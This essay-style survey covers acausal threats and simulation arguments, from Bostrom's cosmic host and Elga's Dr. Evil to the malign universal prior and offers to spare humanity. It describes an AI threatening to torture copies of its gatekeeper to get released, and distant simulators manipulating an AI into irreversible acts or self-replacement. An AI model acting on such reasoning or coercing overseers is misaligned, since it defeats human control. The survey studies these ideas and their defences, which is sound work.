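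### The cosmic host

In the draft manuscript *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) considers a similar possibility without relying on computations that nobody runs. He uses "cosmic host" to mean whatever beings' preferences and agreements dominate the cosmos as a whole. They might be galaxy-spanning civilizations, superintelligences, gods, or simulators who run our world on a computer. Bostrom thinks a host probably exists. For instance, if the universe is infinite and broadly the same everywhere, it contains infinitely many advanced civilizations, although most could never reach Earth.

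The host might still influence places it cannot reach. It can control things that people there care about, and base its actions on its predictions of how those people behave. If they take this into account, the host's preferences affect their choices without any signal passing between them. This influence is acausal, but Bostrom also describes causal routes. A civilization might one day meet a more powerful one, or build a superintelligence that joins the host and brings its builders within the host's reach.

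Bostrom allows for a host that is anything from a group in open conflict to a single being with a single set of goals. Members might agree because advanced societies tend to develop similar values, or because they predict each other's choices and cooperate on that basis. He argues that if they do share norms, humans would have moral and prudential reasons to respect those norms.

This brings Bostrom close to one part of Roko's argument, because the host may want people to build superintelligence. Humans have little power beyond the surface of one planet and little idea what any cosmic norms require. A superintelligence could work out the norms and act on them across a much larger region. Bostrom therefore suggests that the host may oppose delays that would probably stop anyone from ever building one. If the leading developer stops for six months to check its safety measures, competitors will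 eventually catch up, so the pause is likely to end. A six-month worldwide ban could strengthen both the agencies that enforce it and opposition to AI, and might become permanent.

However, Bostrom thinks the host might welcome a superintelligence that cooperates with others and object to one that is antagonistic or quarrelsome. An AI that tortures people for failing to help it would seem to fit the second description. He also does not propose that the host punishes people who refuse to build AI. He recommends humility and asks people to make any superintelligence they build a good "cosmic citizen".

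Even a united host's wishes would be hard to guess. If failed attempts to align AI usually produce AIs with competing and insatiable goals, the host may prefer that people solve alignment first. If nearly all failures produce AIs with the same goal, and most of the host's members are such AIs, it may prefer that people fail. Bostrom does not know which is true, so someone who wanted to please the host would not know whether to work on AI safety or against it.

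## Threats against simulated copies of a person

An AI cannot hurt people who died before it existed, or who live in a part of the universe it can never reach, but it could run a copy of such a person on a computer and hurt the copy. The copy would remember the same life and face the same decision, so the person deciding may be unable to tell whether they are the original. The threat may therefore matter even to someone who doesn't care about copies.

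### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

The philosopher Adam Elga imagined a threat of this kind in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004). Dr. Evil sits in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, preparing to destroy the Earth with a bomb. The Philosophy Defense Force (PDF) tells him in a message that it has just created a duplicate of him, Dup, in a replica of the battlestation. Dup's experiences are indistinguishable from Dr. Evil's at every moment, so Dup is reading the same message. If, within ten minutes, Dup does what would amount to surrendering, the PDF will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him. Dr. Evil knows that the PDF never sends false or misleading messages.

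Elga thinks Dr. Evil should surrender even if he doesn't care what happens to Dup, the only person the message threatens. Dr. Evil knows that two people are in exactly his present state of mind, and he may be the one in the laboratory. If he is, and he refuses, the PDF will torture him. This gives him a selfish reason to surrender, as long as he fears torture more than he values his plans.

Dr. Evil may know all the relevant facts about the world and still not know which person in it he is. Philosophers call this self-locating uncertainty, and it can also be about time. In another of Elga's examples, O'Leary spends a night locked in the trunk of his car. He knows he will wake at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that by 2:00 he will have forgotten the first waking. When he wakes at 1:00, he can't tell which time it is, because he would remember no earlier waking at either time. Similarly, Dr. Evil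 can't use his memories of growing up to work out who he is, because Dup has them too.

### The indifference principle

Elga defends a principle he calls Indifference, which applies to possibilities that involve the same world and differ only in who one is or what time it is. One should give these possibilities equal probability if the people in question are in subjectively indistinguishable states. Dr. Evil should therefore think he is equally likely to be Dup or Dr. Evil.

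To support this, Elga describes a man called Al. While Al sleeps, researchers toss a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads, and duplicate him whatever the result. Let *a* be the probability that Al, on waking, gives to being Al. The coin has no bearing on the duplication, so his probabilities are:

| | He is Al | He is the duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.1 × *a* | 0.1 × (1 − *a*) |
| Tails | 0.9 × *a* | 0.9 × (1 − *a*) |

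Now suppose that the researchers let only one of them wake, Al after heads and the duplicate after tails, and keep the other in a coma. Whoever wakes knows that only the top left and bottom right cells remain possible. Elga argues that this person has learned nothing about the coin and should still give heads a probability of 10%. That requires:

0.1*a* / (0.1*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*)) = 0.1

The only solution is *a* = 1/2. Elga adds that if Al trusted his memories instead, he would wake up and announce with relief, "I made it!" The duplicate would say the same if he woke, and the duplicate is nine times as likely as Al to wake.

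Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, object that the argument is circular. On waking, Al learns that his identity depends on the coin, so he is either Al and it landed heads, or the duplicate and it landed tails. If he starts out 90% sure that he is Al, these two possibilities start out with a probability of 0.09 each, and he should raise his probability for heads from 10% to 50%. He stays at 10% only if he already thinks the two identities equally likely, which is what Elga set out to prove. Elga replied to them by email that the 10% figure could stand as a premise if people find it plausible by itself. Azhar and colleagues don't find it plausible by itself, and their example shows that someone can consistently reject equal probabilities. But they still think equal probabilities are reasonable for a person with no reason to favour either identity,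 and they agree that Dr. Evil should surrender.

### An AI that copies its gatekeeper

In 2010 Stuart Armstrong posted a thought experiment called "The AI in a box boxes you" on LessWrong. A superintelligence runs on an isolated computer and can communicate only by text. Its gatekeeper, Dave, is about to leave without releasing it. The AI tells him that if he doesn't let it out, it will create several million conscious copies of him, all starting in exactly the situation he was in five minutes earlier. If a copy refuses to release the AI, the AI will torture it for a thousand subjective years. The AI then asks Dave how sure he is that he is outside the box.

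The calculation is easier with fewer copies. Suppose that the AI is already running nine, so that ten people face the choice and one of them is the original. By Indifference, Dave's probability of being a copy is 0.9. Let complying cost 5 whoever he is. Refusing costs a copy 100 and costs the original nothing. The expected values are:

- refusing: 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 0 = −90
- complying: −5

Dave therefore complies if he follows causal decision theory (CDT) and cares only about himself. If he is a copy, refusing will cause him to be tortured inside the computer. He doesn't have to think that his choice settles what the original does, so the threat can work without acausal reasoning by the target. Complying is better for him as long as his probability of being a copy is above 5%, and a single copy makes it 50%.

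The answer can change if Dave cares about the world outside. If he is the original, complying releases a dangerous AI and causes a loss *L*. If we ignore the small loss from the act of complying, he should refuse if 0.1 × *L* is greater than 0.9 × 100, that is, if *L* is above 900. With *N* copies, *L* must be above 100 × *N*. If the AI would kill eight billion people, and each death counts as a loss of 10, it would need more than 800 million copies before releasing it became the better choice. A gatekeeper who follows logical decision theory and cares equally about everyone gets the same threshold by treating the decision as one that all the copies share and comparing *N* tortures with *L*.

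Dr. Evil could reason similarly. If he cares more about destroying the Earth than about anything that might happen to him, the possibility that he is Dup gives him no reason to surrender. Nothing Dup does in the laboratory affects the Earth, so his choice matters to his goal only if he is Dr. Evil.

### When the copies may not exist

Elga stipulates that the PDF never misleads anyone, and Armstrong asks readers to consider a version in which Dave knows the AI is trustworthy by design. Without such a guarantee, Dave must first decide whether any copies exist. The indifference principle doesn't settle this, because it applies only to people in the same possible world. Elga rejects as absurd a stronger principle that gives equal probability to all indistinguishable predicaments, including those in different possible worlds. That principle implies that everyone should think they are as likely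 to be a brain in a vat as to be living an ordinary life.

Suppose that, before considering his own place in the story, Dave gives a probability of 0.001 to the AI running copies. Two rules tell him how to proceed from there. Under the self-sampling assumption, he reasons as if he were a random choice from the people in his situation who actually exist. Being in that situation is certain to happen to someone whether or not there are copies, so he leaves the 0.001 alone, and his probability of being a copy is 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009. Under the self-indication assumption, he also counts the fact that he exists as evidence for there being more people in his situation. He multiplies the probability of each possibility by the number of such people in it:

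- copies exist: 0.001 × 10 = 0.01, of which 0.009 belongs to the nine copies
- no copies exist: 0.999 × 1 = 0.999

His probability of being a copy is then 0.009 / 1.009, or about 0.009. The table shows how this probability changes as the number of copies grows while the initial 0.001 stays fixed.

| Number of copies | Chance of being a copy (self-sampling) | Value of refusing | Chance of being a copy (self-indication) | Value of refusing |
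|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.09% | −0.09 | 0.9% | −0.9 |
| 53 | 0.098% | −0.098 | 5.03% | −5.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | −0.1 | 99.9% | −99.9 |

Complying is still worth −5. Under self-sampling, refusing is never worth less than −0.1, so Dave should refuse no matter how many copies the AI claims to run. Under self-indication, he should comply if the AI claims to run at least 53 copies.

Philosophers disagree about which rule is right. Self-indication implies that a person could become almost certain of a theory just because it predicts enormous numbers of people like them, which seems like too weak a reason. Under self-sampling, the answer can depend on which observers one counts as being in one's situation.

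The initial probability should also fall as the claimed number of copies rises. A million copies tortured for a thousand years each would experience a billion years between them. If the AI expected Dave to switch it off in ten minutes, it would have to produce over 50 trillion minutes of experience every minute. Its claim to run a million copies is therefore much harder to believe than a claim to run nine. If the probability starts at 0.001 for nine copies and falls in proportion as the number rises, Dave's chance of being a copy never exceeds about 0.9%, even under self-indication, so he should refuse.

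The AI also needs to know a great deal about Dave to copy him, and a conversation by text would reveal very little of what is in his brain. An inaccurate copy might not notice anything wrong, since it would have no other memories to compare with its own. But Indifference applies only to people whose experiences are indistinguishable, so Dave could not use it to work out how likely he is to be an inaccurate copy. The AI could offer him evidence that it has accurate copies, but it could fake anything it displays on a screen.

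In Armstrong's wording, the AI says it will create the copies only if Dave refuses, which adds another complication. If Dave is sure that the original will comply, he should conclude that no copies will exist, so he is the original and has nothing to fear from refusing. With nine copies and the self-sampling assumption, complying is better only if he thinks the original has more than about a 5.6% chance of refusing. A follower of CDT who becomes convinced by the argument therefore loses the reason to act on it. A follower of evidential decision theory avoids this problem, since complying would be evidence that the original complied too and that nobody is a copy.

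### Consciousness and other objections

A simulated person might behave exactly like Dave and feel nothing. If so, the AI could not torture it, and Dave could infer from his own experiences that he is not a simulation. But he would need to be very confident that the copies are not conscious. If he assigns probability *s* to the nine copies being conscious, refusing is worth −90 × *s* under self-sampling, so he should comply if *s* is above about 5.6%. Under self-indication, the threshold is about 0.6%. This objection doesn't help Dr. Evil, because Dup is a physical duplicate rather than a program.

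In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, Weatherson (2005) argues against the principle itself. One of his objections depends on the difference between risk, where a person has good grounds for a particular probability, and uncertainty, where they don't. How Al's coin lands is a risk because he knows how it is weighted, but he has no similar grounds for assigning a probability to being the duplicate. Weatherson calls getting into a position to treat something as a risk "a cognitive achievement", which ignorance alone cannot provide. Al might do better to give a range of probabilities than to settle on one half.

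This would not free Dave to ignore the AI. If he can say only that his chance of being a copy is between 1% and 99%, the value of refusing is between −1 and −99, while complying is still worth −5. He can no longer decide by comparing the two values, and if he is cautious enough to plan for the worse end of the range, he will comply.

Weatherson also points out that some philosophers think a person's evidence depends on what they know as well as on how things seem to them. On this view, a man who knows he is on the moon has different evidence from a duplicate who only seems to remember arriving there, even though neither can detect the difference. Dr. Evil could then be justified in feeling certain that he is the original, but recommending such certainty is poor practical advice. If all ten Daves trust that they are the original, nine are wrong and the AI tortures them. Weatherson admits that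 the objection won't trouble Elga, who would reject this view of evidence.

His other main objection involves infinity. Suppose that Dr. Evil has made infinitely many copies of a woman called Morgan and numbered them 0, 1, 2 and so on. If each number is equally likely to be hers, each must have a probability of zero, because infinitely many equal probabilities above zero would add up to more than one. Yet she is certain to have some number. Dr. Evil also makes the copies immortal, erases their memories every fifty years and writes on each one how many times he has done so. Morgan now has two numbers, both hidden from her. If she learned that the first was 57, she would be certain that the second was larger, since only 58 of its infinitely many possible values are 57 or less. But if she learned that the second was 68, she would be certain that the first was at least as large.

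Weatherson thinks Indifference is less plausible than the claim that probabilities don't behave like this. He also says the argument can be rebuilt without an actual infinity of copies. Still, the argument gives Dave little comfort, because a box can hold only finitely many copies. Even if Elga's principle fails for infinite collections, assigning equal probabilities could still be sensible for ten people.

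### Why the threatener would run copies

The PDF writes to Dr. Evil while he can still surrender, so it has an ordinary causal reason to threaten him. Because it never misleads anyone, it has to create Dup before it can send the message. Once the ten minutes are over, torturing Dup cannot save the Earth, but the PDF has said it will do so and always does what it says. Its honesty commits it in advance, as the racketeer's arrangement with his partner commits him. The PDF therefore doesn't need to reason acausally, and neither does Armstrong's AI if its design really does prevent it from lying.

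Like Roko's AI, an AI that can lie would do better to bluff and use its limited computing power for something else. If Dave understands this, he has good reason to think the copies are very unlikely to exist.

The threatener's position is different if the original made their choice long ago. Roko's AI might use old records to reconstruct people who refused to help it, put the copies through the same decision, and punish those who refuse again. As with Roko's original threat, an AI that wants only to have existed sooner would need to reason acausally to do this. With the earlier figures for Roko's AI, a policy of running copies gains 10 units if the original would have helped because of it. If running and punishing each copy loses the AI 1 unit, nine copies leave a net gain of 1 and eleven leave a net loss of 1.

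The target can still reason causally, and the possibility of copies extends the threat to people the AI could not otherwise reach. Followers of CDT who expect to die before the AI exists have a selfish reason to obey it if they might be a copy in its power, but not if they are sure that they are the original. This also applies to an AI so far away that no signal could ever pass between it and Earth, provided that it physically exists and can work out enough about people here to copy them.

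The AI could also have causal reasons to run copies. A historian might simulate people from the past to study them, and a cruel AI might do it for pleasure. If the simulator also punished those who refused to help build it, the copies would have the same reason to comply, even though nobody was trying to influence the originals.

Preventing the AI from being built still protects the original person completely, because without the AI there will be no copies. It gives less protection to a person who cannot rule out being a copy. If they are a copy, the AI already exists outside their simulation and may treat their efforts to stop it as a refusal to comply.

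### Copies as a defence

Elga was uncomfortable with his own conclusion because the target can use the same method. Dr. Evil could have prepared for the message by filling his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, each in the same state of mind as his own, and arranging for each to be tortured if it surrendered. When he read the message, he would then think he was probably one of these brains and should refuse. The PDF could respond with thousands of brains and Dr. Evil with millions, so the fate of the Earth could depend on a "brain race".

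Nine defensive copies would be enough to protect Dave from the AI's nine. With 19 people in his situation, refusing would be worth −900/19, or about −47. Complying would be worth about −52, because he would lose the usual 5 and have the same chance of being a copy that suffers for complying as of being one that suffers for refusing. Giving the defensive copies a reward of 100 for refusing would work as well, and nobody would have to torture them. This would make refusing worth 0 on average.

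A person could also adopt a firm policy of refusing, as with Roko's AI. This is more practical for most people, who cannot run copies of themselves. They could promise to run defensive copies later, when computers are powerful enough, but the promise would be hard to believe because the original would already have made their choice by then, and someone who followed CDT would gain nothing by keeping the promise.

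## Distant superintelligences that mislead an AI about where it is

An AI can be as unsure as Dave was about whether it is the original or a copy. A superintelligence in a distant part of the universe might exploit this by running copies of an AI that people have built on Earth. If the AI's goals depend on who is giving it instructions, the superintelligence could redirect it without threatening it, by changing its belief about who is instructing it.

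Yudkowsky called this "probable environment hacking" in *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, an article on Arbital, a reference website he helped found. He credits Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, with recognizing it as a security problem, and mentions an earlier, less general suggestion by Rolf Nelson.

### How the hack works

Suppose developers want an AI to do what they mean, even when they type something slightly different. They could design it to work out what causes the keystrokes it receives, and then do what the people who caused them want. The AI can only infer who those people are.

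Suppose a distant superintelligence runs 999,999 copies of this AI and feeds each the same keystrokes. By Elga's indifference principle, the AI on Earth should think it has one chance in a million of being on Earth. If it is anywhere else, the superintelligence is producing the keystrokes. An AI that wants to please whoever produces them will therefore try to work out what the superintelligence wants. The superintelligence also decides what else is true in its simulations, so it could make the AI confident that a dangerous experiment was safe.

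Yudkowsky expects the hack to work by default under three conditions. When the AI reasons about what causes its inputs, it must consider that it may be one of many similar machines. It must think that distant superintelligences probably follow a logical decision theory and care about what happens in the region that Earth's AI could come to control. And changing its beliefs about its surroundings must be enough to change what it tries to do, as it is for an AI that wants to please whoever is typing.

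The distant superintelligence never sends anything to Earth. Yudkowsky points out that the harm comes from the local AI's own model of that superintelligence. If the AI never thought about distant superintelligences, it would behave normally no matter how many copies of it they ran. Wrongly believing that such copies existed would be enough to make it misbehave.

The distant agent would therefore prefer the AI to believe in copies that the agent never runs. But according to a comment below the article, evidently by Yudkowsky, an early AI takes so little computation to simulate that a superintelligence would run the copies if the AI on Earth could recognize a bluff. The AI's belief that it is probably in a simulation would then be correct, so a safeguard that only removed false beliefs would not help.

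### Solomonoff induction

Christiano reached a similar conclusion in a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?* He started from Solomonoff induction, a theory of ideal prediction that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. The theory's predictor considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far. It gives a program of *L* bits a weight of 2^−*L*, the chance of writing exactly that program by tossing a coin *L* times. Each additional bit halves the weight, so the predictor favours simple explanations. These starting weights are called the universal prior.

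Suppose the data so far are 0101. One 10-bit program produces these digits and then a 0, and three 12-bit programs produce them and then a 1. The weights are:

- next digit 0: 2^−10 = 4/4096
- next digit 1: 3 × 2^−12 = 3/4096

If these were the only programs, the predictor would give 0 a probability of 4/7, or about 57%. The full calculation includes every possible program, some of which run forever without producing anything, so no computer can complete it. The weights also depend on the programming language, because a program that is short in one language may be longer in another.

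The theory is still useful as an idealization. Sterkenburg (2026) notes that researchers now regularly cite it as a possible partial explanation of how modern deep learning works.

### How a short program could take over the predictions

Suppose people on Earth use such a predictor to forecast what a camera will record. A program that describes the true world has to contain the laws of physics and the starting state of the universe. It must also contain instructions for finding the camera in that universe and translating the physical events in it into digits. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy calls these instructions "bridge rules" and says they are very complex.

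A rival program could describe some other universe with simple laws and read its output from a place that is easy to specify. If intelligent life evolves there, it might work out that somebody could be using its universe to make predictions. It could then simulate Earth and write the camera's data in the place where the program reads its output. The program doesn't have to describe these simulators or their plan, because both develop from the laws it contains. It may take an enormous time to run, but Solomonoff induction ignores running time.

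In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu (2020) estimates how short such a program might be. Using Conway's Game of Life as the physics, he allows about 6 bytes for the rules, 8 for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for reading the output, for a total of 16 bytes, or 128 bits. He thinks the true figure could be from 10 to 1,000 bytes. Nobody has found a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, so the 8 bytes are a guess.

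The simulators also have to choose this camera out of everything they could imitate, which makes the combined hypothesis more complex. But they have a reason to choose it if people use predictions of its data to make an important decision. Xu guesses that only one world in a million to one in a billion uses a version of the prior that favours the simulators' universe, and that one decision in a thousand is important. On these guesses, the simulators save about 30 to 40 bits in specifying their target by ignoring everything else. The program for the true world gets no such saving, because the laws of physics don't make a camera a more likely source of the data than a cloud of dust.

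Kosoy gives the example of a rival that is 100 bits shorter overall, which the predictor would consider 2^100, or about 10^30, times as likely as the true world. At first this would do no harm, because the simulators would copy what happens on Earth exactly. Once the predictor relied on them, they could change a forecast at a critical moment. The next observation would show that the forecast was wrong, but by then an AI might have acted on it and done something irreversible. In Kosoy's example, the simulators predict something wonderful if the AI replaces itself with a different AI, which then works for the simulators, and something horrible if it doesn't. Kosoy calls this kind of manipulation an acausal attack.

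*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) quotes a version of the argument by Wei Dai, who helped develop updateless decision theory. Two universes have the same laws of physics. One contains the real planet, Predictoria, and the other, Adversaria, contains a civilization that runs a trillion simulations of Predictoria. If it takes about as many bits to point to any one simulation as to the real planet, each has about the same weight. Together, the simulations then outweigh the real planet by a trillion to one, an advantage of about 40 bits.

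Wyeth used to think that if an ideal predictor took such a simulation seriously, people should too. He changed his mind because Solomonoff induction does not assume that it is running on a computer inside the world it predicts. People already know that anything making predictions about our world is part of it, so they need no further explanation for why the data comes from a machine rather than from inside a star. Lacking that knowledge, the ideal predictor needs an explanation, and a universe full of simulators interested in predictors provides one. Wyeth compares this inference to arguing for a personal God on the grounds that one could easily have been a rock.

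Wyeth still guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice. For it to be malign, Adversaria would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have a great deal of computing power. Its inhabitants would also have to care about influencing universes they can never reach, which he suspects is a philosophical mistake.

### What the simulators would have to know

The post *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (nostalgebraist, 2024) makes the more basic objection that the simulators cannot calculate the universal prior, or simulate anyone who does, because they live inside a computer program. So although they can affect the universal prior, they cannot work out how they want to affect it. They could study people who use a practical approximation, but they could not affect those people's forecasts, because practical methods favour fast programs over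 ones that must simulate a whole universe before producing a forecast.

Simulating the predictor also involves a loop, because the simulators would be simulating a world that contains a predictor simulating them. Each level runs slower than the one outside it, so the simulators would have produced their output long before their simulation reached the moment when the predictor reads it.

One reader replied that the simulators could reason about the predictor without running it in full, just as an adviser can guess what will persuade a government without building a copy of it. Nostalgebraist answered that an idealization can get a system's most important features wrong by leaving out something that looks small. That seems a fair reason to ask for more detail, but it doesn't show that shortcuts are impossible.

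Another critic doubted that the simulators could know where to write their message. They can study the laws of their universe from the inside, but they can't learn from observation which events the program outputs. In an exchange below *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, the critic imagines a program with 80 output instructions, each with three options. That leaves 3^80 possibilities, or about 10^38, and intelligence would not help the simulators choose between them.

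Christiano accepted that the superintelligences would never get "any feedback about whether any of this works", but he thought they could write the same message in many places, such as in the highest-energy events they could create or in patterns the size of stars. They would reach only a tiny fraction of the possible outputs, but Christiano thought an ordinary camera on Earth corresponds to a much smaller fraction, because nobody designed the camera to be easy to find. Even if a civilization has only a 1% probability of trying this, that adds less than 7 bits to the complexity of the hypothesis.

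The outcome depends on whether the simulators' hypothesis or the true world has the smaller total, and nobody can calculate either total. A difference of 20 bits makes the one with the smaller total a million times as likely as the other. Xu's estimate of 10 to 1,000 bytes spans almost 8,000 bits, which is too wide to show which total is smaller.

### The same result without Solomonoff induction

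Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks that Solomonoff induction only makes the problem harder to understand. He imagines an honest AI, the Oracle, that only makes forecasts. Humanity is in a territorial dispute with aliens and asks the Oracle whether, in ten years, its president will be satisfied with going to war or with giving in. Ordinary evidence favours war. But the Oracle thinks that simulated Oracles probably far outnumber real ones at such moments, and that most simulators have values more like the aliens' than ours. It recommends giving in because it expects these simulators to show it a satisfied president if it does.

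The aliens take over a farmer's planet, and he objects that nobody would bother to simulate him in detail just to influence an Oracle. He has good reason to think he is real, and the Oracle has good reason to think it isn't, even though they live in the same world. Kosoy makes the same point in a review of Xu's post. In her view, any powerful AI is at risk if it prefers simple explanations, treats its own observations as the thing to be explained, and can reason well about what other civilizations might do.

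Matolcsi thinks the main mistake was to ask for probabilities when what matters is expected value. Suppose there is one real Oracle for every 999,999 simulated ones. The real Oracle's advice affects a region worth a billion units, while each simulated Oracle's advice affects only 10 units' worth of simulated events. Weighted by their probabilities, the two cases count as follows:

- real: 0.000001 × 1,000,000,000 = 1,000
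- simulated: 0.999999 × 10, or about 10

The real case counts for about a hundred times as much, so the Oracle should give the advice that is best if it is real, despite being almost certain that it isn't.

This defence requires an AI that already knows what is valuable. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes aliens who build physical copies of Earth, which it calls zoos, and use tiny machines to interfere with events there. If the AI overestimates the value of some region of space, the aliens could give the zoos access to that region to make decisions made in the zoos seem important. A commenter adds that an AI might learn its values by watching a human teacher, in which case aliens who could corrupt its predictions about the teacher could also corrupt its values.

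### Why the distant agent would do it

The AI on Earth doesn't need to reason acausally in any of these cases. It forms a belief about where it is and acts on that belief, as an AI that follows causal decision theory (CDT) would. The distant agent's motive is acausal, because it spends resources on simulations that cannot physically affect Earth.

The calculation is the same as for Roko's AI and a frightened donor, but the agent could gain much more. If control of Earth's future is worth 1,000,000 units to the agent and running the copies uses resources worth 100, it breaks even when the AI on Earth has a 0.0001 higher probability of serving an agent that really runs copies than one that doesn't. An advanced AI might also be far better than a human at predicting a superintelligence, so its choice could really depend on whether the agent runs the copies.

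A distant agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) would see running copies as a waste of resources, because nothing it does can change what the AI on Earth believes. An AI that understood this would not expect such an agent to run copies, so the hack would fail. An agent that follows evidential decision theory instead of a logical decision theory could still have a reason to run them. It has not observed what the AI on Earth decides, so running copies could be evidence that the AI decides as the agent wants.

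A few causal motives could replace this reasoning, but they change the case:

- **Sending a message.** If the agent is close enough for signals to reach Earth, it could send proof that it is running copies, as the Philosophy Defense Force does with Dr. Evil. An agent too far away to send signals has no such option.
- **Running simulations for other reasons.** Matolcsi suggests that advanced civilizations might simulate young ones to learn how they think. This could make the AI doubt that it is on Earth, but the researchers would have no reason to reward it for serving them. If they did so for amusement, they would resemble the Hobgoblin, which influences people only by accident.
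- **Living inside the predictor.** If a machine on Earth actually ran the program that contains Christiano's simulators, whatever they wrote would physically change its output. Simulators who followed CDT and thought this possible would have a reason to write a message. But no practical machine could run a universe for long enough to produce them. It would have to reason about them without running them, and then they could have no physical influence on it.

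For an agent that is truly out of reach and wants to control Earth, acausal reasoning is therefore essential.

The AI on Earth might use acausal reasoning to defend itself. In the discussion of Wyeth's post, one reader proposed that it refuse to do what the simulators want, since they run simulations only because they expect it to comply. Another replied that the AI needs beliefs about its situation to choose any policy, and that the simulators have corrupted the prior behind those beliefs.

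Each reader seems right about a different version. When the simulators promise rewards and punishments, as in Kosoy's example, the AI faces something like a threat, and a policy of refusing could make the simulations pointless. Matolcsi's Oracle can't adopt such a policy, because it only reports what it expects to happen, and people on Earth act on the answer.

### Defences in the AI's design

Developers can also protect the AI by ordinary cause and effect, by building it so that the hack fails. They don't have to influence the distant agent, but if that agent correctly predicts that the hack will fail, it also has no reason to run the copies.

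Yudkowsky recommends that any AI short of a fully autonomous one avoid thinking about distant superintelligences at all, if possible. This would prevent the hack completely, since the harm comes from the AI's model of them. It seems feasible for an AI with a narrow job, such as designing enzymes. A commenter on his article, evidently Christiano, thought it futile to try to keep a sophisticated AI from considering scenarios that humans can already imagine. Yudkowsky also hopes for alarms that would go off when an AI began to imagine such an agent, but they would have to recognize the thought whatever form it took.

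Changing the prior is another possibility. Schmidhuber (2002) objected that the universal prior gives high probability to data that are extremely hard to compute, and proposed a "speed prior" that favours data a computer can produce quickly. Xu describes a simple version that divides each program's weight by its running time. A program that takes 10^30 times as many steps as its rival then loses its 100-bit advantage in Kosoy's example. *Some problems with making induction benign* argues that this may not be enough, because a program could be short and fast if it reasoned about the aliens in general terms without simulating them. A reader asked how such a program could know what the aliens would write, and nobody answered.

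Xu also considers choosing the programming language at random, for instance by basing it on very precise historical data. The simulators could then target a particular version of the prior only if they reproduced that history exactly. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2026) suggests a more direct standard, which is that any prior must give negligible probability to sceptical scenarios, such as one in which he is really Napoleon on a battlefield and only seems to be typing in a café. Weighting programs by length alone does not guarantee that a prior meets this standard.

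Kosoy would remove the bridge rules. In her theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, a hypothesis describes which computations the universe is running, without giving special status to what one agent observes. This removes the penalty on the true world for the AI being in one particular place. She conjectures, but has not proved, that different agents in the same universe would reach similar beliefs under this theory. If so, an AI could not become convinced that it was in a simulation while the farmer had good reason to disagree.

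The simplest defence is to connect some of the AI's behaviour directly to its inputs, which protects people without settling any question about priors or decision theory. An AI designed to stop when its programmers want it to stop may decide that its programmers are simulators who want it to continue. If it is instead designed to stop when a particular wire carries a signal, the people on Earth who control the wire can stop it even if it is certain that it is in a simulation.

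A stop switch can limit the damage if the AI makes only a few mistakes before people correct it. The commenter, evidently Christiano, contrasts this with the much worse case of an AI that is 99.999% sure it is in a simulation and could make tens of thousands of mistakes. He would call that a failure to learn, because an AI that had wrongly expected interference a hundred times should stop expecting it.

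How quickly the AI learns that it isn't in a simulation depends on how strongly it first believed that it was. Suppose the simulation hypotheses start with a 100-bit advantage and predict a 50% chance of interference at each important decision. Each decision that passes without interference halves their weight relative to the true world, so erasing the advantage takes 100 such decisions. Wei Dai adds that the simulators could keep starting new simulations from the latest events on Earth, which would stop the hypotheses' combined weight from falling. People would then have to keep correcting the AI, which would be possible only if all its mistakes were reversible.

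## Offers to an unaligned AI to spare humanity

People could also use simulations to protect themselves. Suppose an unaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with human interests, takes over the world. If it suspects it is in a simulation run by people who reward AIs for sparing humanity, it may spare humanity even if it is not in one.

Rolf Nelson proposed this idea on an internet message board in 2007 and developed it on a blog. His post *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007) compares it to the threat against Dr. Evil. Nelson doubted that Elga himself would surrender in Dr. Evil's place.

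### Nelson's coin toss

Nelson explained the idea with a puzzle. Alice and Bob both offer to build a friendly AI. One would succeed, and the other would accidentally build an AI that cares only about its own reward signal, but nobody can tell which is which. Suppose Bob would fail. If a coin toss decides who gets the job, people have a 50% chance of a good result.

Nelson proposes that Alice announce before the toss what her AI will do if she wins. Her AI will build the AI that Bob would have built and give it the observations it would have had if Bob had won. Alice's AI will let the simulated AI keep its reward if it takes over but leaves people reasonably free, and will switch it off if it mistreats them.

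Bob's AI gets a reward of 1 if it takes over without regard for people, and 0.999 if it takes over but treats them decently. If it gives probability *p* to being in Alice's simulation, mistreating people has an expected reward of 1 − *p*, so treating them decently is better whenever *p* is above 0.001. The AI gives shorter explanations more weight, as Solomonoff induction does, so treating people decently is still better if the explanation on which it is simulated is up to about 10 bits longer than the one on which it is real.

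Bob's AI can follow causal decision theory (CDT), for the same reason as Dave, the gatekeeper who might be a copy. Alice can too, if she is able to bind her AI before the toss, because Bob's AI may read her announcement and behave better. But if she wins without having bound her AI, following CDT would lead her to break her promise, because Bob's AI would exist only inside the simulation and running it would achieve nothing for her.

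Because people today may not know which promise would work best, Nelson suggested an "Open Promise". After building a friendly AI, people would ask it which promise they should have made, considering only those that use about a hundred-thousandth of their resources or less, and then keep that promise. He thought the whole strategy had a small but not negligible chance of working. *Message to Any Future AI* takes up his idea in a text addressed to the AI, and argues that the AI is probably in a simulation that tests its benevolence towards humans.

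### Matolcsi's offer

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, gives a more detailed version that relies on rewarding the AI. He assumes that some civilizations like ours will align a superintelligence and come to control a large part of the universe. They could then run many simulations of societies about to build advanced AI. He also assumes that an AI just clever enough to take over the world could not tell such a simulation from reality.

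To earn the payment, a simulated AI must prevent other dangerous AIs from appearing and otherwise leave people alone. It must also change its code so that it will never harm them and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. If it does, the simulators reveal themselves and give it 10 real planets. An AI that refuses gets, at best, a server to run on.

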